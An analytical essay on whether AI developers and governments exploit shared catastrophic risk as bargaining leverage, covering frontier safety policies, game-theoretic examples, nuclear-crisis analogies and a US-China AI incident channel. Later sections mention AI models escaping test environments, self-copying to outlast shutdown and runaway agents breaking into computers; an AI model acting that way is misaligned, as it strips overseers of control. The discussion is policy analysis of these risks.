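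GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises two reasons for the change. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would require expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because declaring a model "highly capable" can still lead to a delay.

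Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is meant to reassure them. A rival that spends time on safety has less reason to fear that Anthropic will use that time to overtake it. To protect itself, Anthropic also limits how long it will wait when it is ahead.

The policy could also put pressure on rivals. Anthropic declines to commit itself to a pause, its rivals can read this, better safeguards on their part would lower the danger, and Anthropic wants them to adopt such safeguards. That comes close to meeting all four conditions for leverage, but the policy differs from brinkmanship in Anthropic's reason for carrying on. If rivals could not change their behaviour, a developer using the danger as leverage would gain nothing by maintaining it, whereas Anthropic's stated reason, that it would fall behind, would still apply. If that reason is sincere, the risk is a by-product of competition.

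A company could put pressure on its rivals without meaning to, but any pressure from Anthropic's policy is probably weak. Suppose a rival puts the harm of a catastrophe at 1,000 and the cost of better safeguards at 10. If it expects that improving its safeguards would lead Anthropic to delay, and that the delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, the delay is worth only 2 to it. The rival would need some other reason to improve its safeguards, such as the danger from its own models.

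### The right to follow a careless rival

Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

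Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. The wording may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the framework to classify the company's newest model.

OpenAI uses the clause to protect itself and makes no demands in it. If the company keeps its promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk, it has no extra danger to threaten anyone with. But it may be easy for OpenAI to claim it has kept the promise, because once a careless rival has released a system that helps people build weapons, a second such system adds less risk than the first did, and OpenAI itself judges how much less.

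Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This also protects the company from having to take precautions alone.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models why developers want such reservations. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, and the least restricted system alone determines the chance of a catastrophe. A developer that is stricter than a rival therefore gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restriction. Which levels can last depends on the most reckless developer, the one that values winning most relative to survival.

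In an invented example, two developers each choose strict or loose restrictions on their systems. The chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent if both are strict and 4 per cent if either is loose, and a loosely restricted system beats a strict one two times in three. If both start out strict, a developer gains by loosening its restrictions only if winning is worth more than about 21 per cent of the harm from a catastrophe. Once one does so, the other should follow however much it values winning, because the 4 per cent risk already exists and following raises its chance of winning from a third to a half. If a loosely restricted system were certain to beat a strict one, the threshold for the first developer would fall to about 6.5 per cent.

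Polborn also finds that two competitors are more reckless than a larger group, in which a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that only the least restricted system matters. If five developers each create a separate 2 per cent risk, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. If one developer eliminated its share, the total would fall to about 7.8 per cent, even if nobody followed. Anthropic's case against pausing alone is therefore weaker for the danger that its own model escapes its control than for dangers that any one careless developer would create anyway, such as a model that helps people make weapons.

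### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 leading developers began openly asking for restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted him alongside Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

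On September 12 Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match that commitment. Elon Musk also supported Amodei. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major developers, although other forces were still pushing for speed.

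Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They can resign or speak out, but most do not decide whether their company keeps training models, so such a letter is a warning or a request rather than a threat to increase the danger.

An executive's appeal to government is harder to classify. It resembles leverage because his company keeps building a technology he calls dangerous while he asks for a law that would reduce the danger. But the law would restrict his own company as well as its rivals, and Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

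In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) criticises people who imagine that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because developers can change the odds by how they work. By contrast, someone making a threat that leaves something to chance needs others to believe that he cannot fully control what happens.

### What came of the pledges

Anthropic let METR examine internal data and interview its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The estimate appeared on November 5, less than eight weeks after Amodei's essay, so it is weak evidence of whether the essay changed anything. It also doesn't show that Anthropic has reached its own "highly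 capable" level, which the company assesses by comparing overall progress with the fastest rate it achieved over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

The six-week delay that Amodei announced on November 30 lowered the danger slightly, and he asked rivals for nothing in return. He said Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects have continued in the meantime.

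Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day. Restraint may be good publicity, but it is unclear how much the essay contributed to the rise, because a broker also recommended the shares that day and the company joined an MSCI stock index. UA.News also quotes the journalist Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slower race would help developers financially because each new model costs so much more than the last.

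Amodei's second essay turned the earlier appeal into principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, submit to outside tests, and give evaluators access similar to an employee's. A government body could block unsafe models. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more capable one.

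A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as they proved their safeguards. Altman and Brockman would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control. UA.News notes that they did not say what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

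Industry-wide coordination has made less progress. The authorities might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. By the start of December the two companies had published separate proposals and taken separate steps, but had not jointly committed to slow down.

Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so.

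Anthropic does try to influence its rivals in another way, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. This is leverage, but it works through the risk of losing talented staff. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic must stay near the front for this to work, which also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

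### Do companies exploit talk of extinction?

Some critics see AI companies' warnings about extinction as a strategy. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future extinction to draw attention away from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only they can control the technology.

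Kayser-Bril's main example is the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Musk signed it, but neither he nor any other executive who supported it paused. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

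These events fit his explanation, but they also fit others. The letter asked for a pause that would "include all key actors", so a signatory who carried on when others refused was not breaking its terms. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, that year, which makes his motives easier to doubt, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, placed extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission did not make its main proposal to relax it until November 2025. Kayser-Bril himself thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they planned it together.

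In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines a different argument, that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes OpenAI's warning to the American government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", along with a similar appeal from Google. Abiri thinks the argument survives because it suits companies that want to avoid oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

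Abiri replies that leads in AI do not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that well-designed rules often help innovation, and that deregulation makes every country less safe by spreading dangerous capabilities. The shrinking gap is good evidence that a few months of extra speed gained little at the time. It is less convincing as a reply to people who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly, because they think even a short lead could then become permanent. They might also treat a close rival as a reason to hurry.

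A company that uses this argument is lobbying, not practising brinkmanship. The danger it describes would come from China, and the company does not offer to lower that danger itself. OpenAI came closer to making an ordinary threat in May 2023, when Altman said it might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Europeans would have lost a service but would not have faced a greater risk of catastrophe. A few days later, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

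Companies can also profit from the regulation they ask for. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas politicians are debating AI publicly, before wary voters, which weakens the companies' influence.

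Companies' private lobbying is a better test of their sincerity than their essays. Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI answers that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public, and one of the company's chief lobbyists promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei wrote a month later that states should remain free to set stricter rules. These episodes are reasons to distrust what companies say about regulation, but neither company offered to reduce a catastrophic risk in exchange for something.

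### What would prove a threat

No AI developer is publicly known to have threatened to raise the risk of catastrophe, or refused to lower it, to win a concession from a rival or a government. The closest documents are the conditional policies, which the companies say they adopted for competitive reasons.

The clearest proof of such a threat would be a private message in which a developer said what it wanted in return for adding a safeguard or delaying a model. Another sign would be a developer holding back a cheap safeguard until a government dropped a law, even though the safeguard was ready and the developer could use it without falling behind. A developer that accepted the risk only as a by-product would have no reason to wait. Historians know a great deal about the cigarette makers' strategy because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents, but nobody has published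 comparable documents about AI companies.

Evidence of this kind could also come from employees. Anthropic promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees and not to impose agreements that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These rules would make it harder to keep a threat secret, although executives could still make one without putting it in a risk report.

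A developer that threatened to move its training to a country with weaker safety rules would be harder to judge. The government might give way because it feared losing jobs and tax revenue, as it might with any large employer. The threat would be brinkmanship only if the developer were counting on the government's fear of a catastrophe.

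## Where does the comparison between nuclear crises and AI competition fail?

Nobody is publicly known to have used an AI catastrophe as a bargaining threat, but writers often describe AI competition in the language of nuclear crises. In his September 2026 column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Andreas Kluth borrowed Schelling's image of two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, because the fire would kill them both, but each can behave in ways that make an accidental fire more likely. Kluth thinks AI companies are in much the same position, and so are the United States and China. He compares their race to a game of Chicken in which the crash would be extinction.

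Nuclear crises and AI competition both involve a shared danger that nobody fully controls, and in both, each side would like the other to slow down first. The analogy can be useful without matching in every respect. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, values it as a framework for analysing strategy and as a source of warnings about policies that failed.

Whether the AI race is a game of Chicken depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose that, for each side, a catastrophe is worth −100, winning the race 3 and losing it −3, and that two racers are equally likely to win. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent when one side races and 10 per cent when both do, racing against a rival that will not stop is worth −10 and stopping is worth −5, so it is better to stop. With these payoffs the game is Chicken, and a government gains by convincing its rival that it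 will never slow down.

If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent whether one side races or both do, a side whose rival is racing gets −10 for racing and −13 for stopping, so it should race too. If its rival stops, it should also stop, because mutual restraint is worth 0 and racing alone is worth −7. The game is then a Stag Hunt, and a government that vows never to slow down only gives its rival a reason to speed up. Kluth hopes the United States and China will start playing a Stag Hunt, but they cannot simply choose which game they are in.

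### The risky act pays

A nuclear alert has no benefit by itself. A government orders one to win a concession, and is glad to end it once it succeeds. A more capable AI model, by contrast, brings revenue, and perhaps military power, even if nobody concedes anything. Kluth adds that the benefits of superintelligence could be much larger than those of nuclear technology, which were mainly electricity.

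The benefits of AI development make a government's threat to continue easy to believe, but they also make the government harder to persuade to stop. Suppose a month of development brings a government 3 units of benefit and 1 unit of expected harm. It would then lose 2 units for each month it stopped. A rival would have to offer something worth at least that much every month, and be able to withdraw it if the work resumed. A single concession would not be enough, because the government could take it and carry on. In a nuclear crisis with the same expected harm and no benefit from continuing, the government would gain 1 unit a month by stopping.

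The profit from AI also makes a threat harder to recognize, because a government using the danger as leverage behaves much like one that only wants to win the competition.

Some moves in nuclear crises also benefit the side that makes them. The Soviet missiles in Cuba brought most large American cities within range, and the Pakistani soldiers at Kargil held heights above an important Indian road. Both governments gave up these advantages under pressure, so having an advantage does not rule out a bargain. But neither advantage supported an industry whose investors expected it to grow, as advances in AI do.

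### Would the winner escape nuclear retaliation?

The prize would be greatest if advanced AI let one state disarm all the others. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, lists three ways some theorists think this could happen. A state might use AI to locate all of an enemy's nuclear weapons and destroy them at once, to disable the networks that command them, or to greatly improve missile defence.

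Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that any of these would work against a prepared state, partly because a disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at the same time, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need about a 99.95 per cent chance against each weapon. Fearon adds that even a superintelligent system could not foresee a decision that a general made by tossing a coin in private.

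That calculation treats every weapon as a separate target, but a cyberattack on the command network might disable many at once. Fearon answers that governments can isolate these systems from outside networks much more strictly than they do now. The effect would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before its opponent recovered.

Missile defence has a different weakness in that it cannot stop bombs delivered by other means. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

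Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Nuclear weapons turned it into an auction of the kind Powell modelled, in which states bid by raising the risk of nuclear war. North Korea has 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A nuclear-armed country that lost the AI race could also use ordinary brinkmanship, raising the risk of nuclear war if the winner made demands on its vital interests.

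The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and that the arms race to restore the ability to retaliate would also be dangerous. He makes an exception for an AI system that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders, and says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. If he is otherwise right, winning the AI race would bring a smaller military advantage than many competitors expect, and a government that understood this would have less reason to take a large risk to win.

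### What a concession cannot undo

A developer that publishes an AI model cannot recall the copies, whereas governments can withdraw or dismantle nuclear weapons. Khrushchev ended the Cuban crisis by shipping his missiles home, and South Africa built six nuclear warheads and later dismantled them. Nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a technology as widely usable as AI, according to a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article on the limits of the nuclear analogy, quoted in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the article, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models, whereas governments can track the material for a bomb.

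In AI competition, a threat to publish another dangerous model loses leverage as the danger spreads, because conceding does not remove the risk from models already published. Suppose those models create a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a rival's next model would add another percentage point. If the target would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe and 20 by conceding, it should refuse, because stopping the next model reduces its expected loss by only 10. Had the rival made the same demand before anyone published a model, conceding could have removed the whole 3 per cent risk, an expected loss of 30, and the target should have accepted. In a nuclear crisis, the pressure to concede usually rises with the danger, because a settlement can end nearly all of it.

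Threatening to publish a dangerous model is like threatening to tip Schelling's rowing boat, because publication creates the whole danger at once. A developer that lets customers use the model on its own computers can adjust the danger more easily, since it can withdraw access. Much of the danger may also lie in systems nobody has built yet, which a concession could still prevent.

### Disagreement about the danger

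Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and Amodei has put it at 10 to 25 per cent. Others think the danger is negligible. These figures are personal judgments, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

Disagreement about the size of the risk changes who has the advantage. Two governments might each be willing to stop racing if the risk exceeded 1 per cent a year. If one believes the risk is 5 per cent and the other believes it is 0.1 per cent, the first wants to stop and the second carries on. In Powell's auction, the winner knowingly accepts more danger than the loser would. Here the sceptical government may get its way without doing so. The worried government cannot frighten its opponent by racing harder, and would do better to offer evidence that the risk is high.

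Estimates of the risk also differed during the Cuban crisis, when Kennedy's highest was at least thirty times Ellsberg's. But leaders disagreed about how likely a nuclear war was, not about what it would do, because they had seen the atomic bombings of 1945. AI has had no comparable event, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval published in Russian. The article says that recent reports of AI models escaping from test environments caused alarm in Washington but remain ambiguous and remote from most people's lives.

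A disaster that left no doubt about the danger would strengthen the case for regulation. It would also make the danger easier to use as leverage, because threats would then frighten governments that had ignored it.

### What outsiders can see

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* recounts that Altman and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, have both pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for overseeing AI. The agency's inspectors can weigh and seal nuclear material, but AI would be harder to inspect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are often the same. Inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to check either.

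A government that wanted to use AI as leverage would have to reveal work it might prefer to hide. Secrecy does make bluffing easier, since a government could claim to be close to building a dangerous system when it was not. But its rival could respond by speeding up its own work or attacking.

The best answer to this pessimism is to monitor computer chips. Brundage points out that a chip can perform only so many calculations per second, and that the supply chain for the most advanced chips is concentrated enough that locating them is feasible. Inspectors could then account for what most of them were doing and try to keep the unexplained remainder, or "dark compute", to an acceptable level.

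As a hypothetical example, suppose a country has a million advanced chips and a dangerous training run needs 100,000. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of the chips, the remaining 50,000 are too few for the run, but if they can account for only 85 per cent, the remaining 150,000 are enough. The share they need to account for may also change. If better training methods halved the number of chips needed, 50,000 would be enough.

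### Companies make the moves

Governments built nuclear weapons and have kept them under strict control, while private companies with strong commercial motives build most advanced AI. Gibbons still sees a similarity in how few people make the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of the leading AI companies decide whether to release models that could harm millions. She notes that the harm from a model comes later, when people misuse it on a large scale.

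A chief executive is easier to restrain than a president in a crisis. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he returned within days only because employees and investors supported him. An executive who openly threatened a catastrophe to gain leverage could expect resignations, lawsuits and perhaps a criminal investigation, which are good reasons to keep such a threat private or never make it.

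Because AI companies are privately owned, a government could warn its rival that it might not be able to restrain them, as Montcalm warned about his allies at Fort William Henry. This warning would be hard to believe from Washington or Beijing, since either could probably stop a large training run. If it were true, the government would have little to offer in return for a concession, because the companies might continue after its rival had conceded.

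LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A government that succeeded at home could make promises to a rival and keep them. It would also gain the control it needs to use the danger as leverage.

The contrast with nuclear crises is only partial, since Kennedy and Khrushchev did not control every move in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis either. But they could settle it between them, whereas a settlement on AI between the US and Chinese governments would have to change what several competing companies did every day.

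### A danger that builds over months

*Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's research centre CISAC, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. Nuclear winter is the long cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities might cause. The article warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack could encourage the same all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous.

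Schelling described the brink as a slope, and risk also rises gradually in AI competition, but over a longer period. If a 5 per cent risk builds up evenly over the thirteen days of the Cuban crisis, each day of delay adds about 0.4 percentage points. If the same risk builds up over two years, each day adds about 0.007 points. In the slower case, a government that is unsure what to do can wait a week for better information with little added risk, and then wait another week.

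In Powell's and Nalebuff's models, how quickly the danger grows should not matter, because states respond only to the total risk. But real governments have elections, and a president who expects to leave office before the worst of the danger arrives is under less pressure to concede than the total risk would suggest. A slow danger also gives a government time to exploit it quietly, by occasionally delaying a safety measure for a month, without any act as visible as a blockade.

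A competitor could still deliberately create a crisis by setting a deadline. For example, companies plan large training runs in advance, so a government could promise to cancel one if its rival agreed to terms before it began. A sudden acceleration in AI research would also shorten the period over which the risk builds, possibly to a few weeks.

### When the AI system acts

Kluth thinks the Cold War comparisons fail when AI models become players themselves. In his version of the gasoline room analogy, the matches spark on their own and build new matches. Nuclear weapons made no decisions, and after every accident in the Cuban crisis, a human still had to decide what to do next.

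An AI system that acts on its own makes it easier to create the uncontrolled risk that Schelling's kind of threat needs. But if the opponent gives way, the system is not bound by the agreement between the two sides. If it has copied itself to computers elsewhere, its owner may be unable to end the danger, so the opponent has no reason to make concessions in return for a promise to do so.

The two governments might try to deter the AI system directly, but they would need something they could threaten to harm. Nuclear deterrence threatens cities, and an AI system has no cities, territory or population. Its operators can threaten to shut it down, but that will influence it only if it foresees the shutdown, wants to avoid it and has no copy running elsewhere.

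Governments have long had a similar problem with their own armies, which must be strong enough to fight but could use that strength to seize power. Rulers who fear a coup divide commands, restrict information and promote loyal officers over able ones, although this makes the army worse at fighting. Developers who confine an AI system also give up some of its usefulness. Both kinds of control take continuing effort. A state that had promised its rival to keep an AI system under control would have to do so again with every new version, and the rival would have to keep checking.

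For now, people can still intervene, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. As long as a developer can intervene, it can offer some relief from the shared risk. Kluth's demand that people stay in control and that AI go no faster than human speed would preserve that ability. If developers lost it, they could no longer bargain by offering relief, and rival governments would face AI as a common opponent.

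AI might make nuclear brinkmanship easier even if it is a poor instrument of brinkmanship itself. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which is consistent with their earlier experiments on automation. The catastrophe would then be a nuclear war, and a government that kept the ability to switch the AI system off could do so once its opponent conceded.

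## What takes the profit out of raising a shared risk?

A government that can end a shared danger as soon as its opponent gives way has a reason to maintain the danger until then. The danger would be useless for bargaining if any of the four conditions for leverage were missing, for example if a concession would not reduce the danger. But most ways of removing a condition need the consent of the side that benefits from the danger, which may refuse.

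Suppose one state sends naval patrols close to another's coast, and the coastal state wants them to stop. A year of patrols carries a 2 per cent chance of a war that would cost the coastal state 100, and an end to the patrols would be worth 3 to it. A hotline would cut the chance of war to 0.5 per cent, but the patrols would then be safe enough to continue indefinitely. By accepting the hotline, the coastal state expects to lose 0.5. If it refuses, there is a chance c that the danger will persuade the other state to stop, and otherwise it expects to lose 2. Refusing is better if

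3c − 2(1 − c) > −0.5

which means that c must be above 30 per cent. A coastal state that thinks its rival will probably keep coming should accept the hotline, while one with reasonable hopes of scaring the rival off should not.

### Seat belts for speeding drivers

In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the path of an American one in the Taiwan Strait, at a distance of about 150 yards. The next day, at a security conference in Singapore, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said that foreign warships and aircraft could prevent such incidents by staying away from China, and advised other countries to "mind your own business". Li wanted an end to the encounters that Washington wanted to make safer through rules.

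American officials and analysts report that their Chinese counterparts have compared such rules to seat belts for a speeding driver, who will go faster if he feels safe. If a safety measure halves the danger of each patrol and the United States then doubles its patrols, the total risk is unchanged and China has more patrols to put up with. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that real drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by taking more risks. Later research mostly found that seat belts save lives on balance, so drivers seem to cancel out only part of the benefit, but nobody has comparable figures for naval patrols.

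China has also cut off communication to protest other matters. It cancelled three sets of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. Kurt Campbell, President Biden's adviser on Asia, complained in 2021 that the existing hotlines had rung for hours in an empty room.

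None of this proves that Chinese leaders want the danger as leverage. An officer on duty may have no authority to answer a foreign call in a crisis. Beijing also considers American surveillance near its coast illegitimate, and agreeing on how to conduct it safely might look like accepting it. China has also agreed to some safeguards. It signed an agreement on maritime consultations in 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014 and 2015, and it restored military talks after Biden met Xi Jinping in November 2023.

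### What the nuclear powers agreed to

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which Schelling had supported, and it opened that August. It was a teletype, not a telephone. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave translators and advisers time to work on the exact text.

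The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first used in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to warn that his country might take military action unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria, and a ceasefire took effect the same day.

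A hotline therefore reduces the chance that one side misreads an accident, but it doesn't remove any of the four conditions. It can even help a government that is using danger as leverage, because that government can use the line to state its exact demands and promise to stop once they are met. Nobody knows how many wars the hotline has prevented, if any.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 comes closer to removing the means of raising the danger. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had spent years harassing each other, sometimes colliding. Under the agreement, crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They must keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. Naval officers from the two countries meet every year to review complaints.

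American naval officials later said that serious incidents had become much rarer. Relations improved generally around the time of the agreement, which may explain part of the decline, but the annual meetings continued when relations worsened again in the 1980s. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. The Soviet Union nevertheless accepted that right the following year.

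The Soviet Union may have agreed to these rules because its own fleet had grown. By 1972 the two navies were following each other around the world, and each could expect to suffer from the other's recklessness. China's position is different, since American ships patrol near its coast far more often than Chinese ships patrol near America's. The United States protected its freedom of action in 1972 by rejecting a Soviet proposal for fixed minimum distances between ships.

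Launch notifications remove a danger that benefits neither side. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have had to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, stating the date, the launch area and the planned impact area. The notices pass through centres that both governments staff around the clock. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending them. China gave the United States some notice before it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

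Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the warning never got to the radar crews, and the alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin. A state that announces a test can still use it to intimidate a rival, but it gives up the chance to frighten the rival with a launch that might be a real attack.

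### A warning line for AI

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the next exchange would take place by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports the Chinese account, in which the first session had already taken place during trade talks earlier that month. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both the dialogue and the trade talks. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

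Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He points out that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects alerts to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

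The channel could prevent a government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack. Suppose the victim's retaliation would do 100 units of harm to the responsible country, and an alert cuts the chance of retaliation from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Sending the alert then reduces that country's expected harm by 1.5 units. The country will stay silent if admitting the incident would do it more harm than that, by revealing military secrets or causing embarrassment. An attacker could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident.

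Like the nuclear hotline, the channel helps governments see a danger, but they can still create one just as easily. The dialogue could do more. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He had earlier suggested discussing how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. If governments share safety methods freely, neither can later trade them for a concession. Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin on November 24 that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before releasing a system.

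Progress since September has been mostly verbal. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) also reports that a meeting between the two presidents and Putin produced only an agreement to keep discussing nuclear risks.

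Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would rule out creating an uncontrolled risk by letting a machine decide whether to attack. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements released after the talks mentions the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. A government that wanted to frighten its rival could also simply claim to have handed control to a machine.

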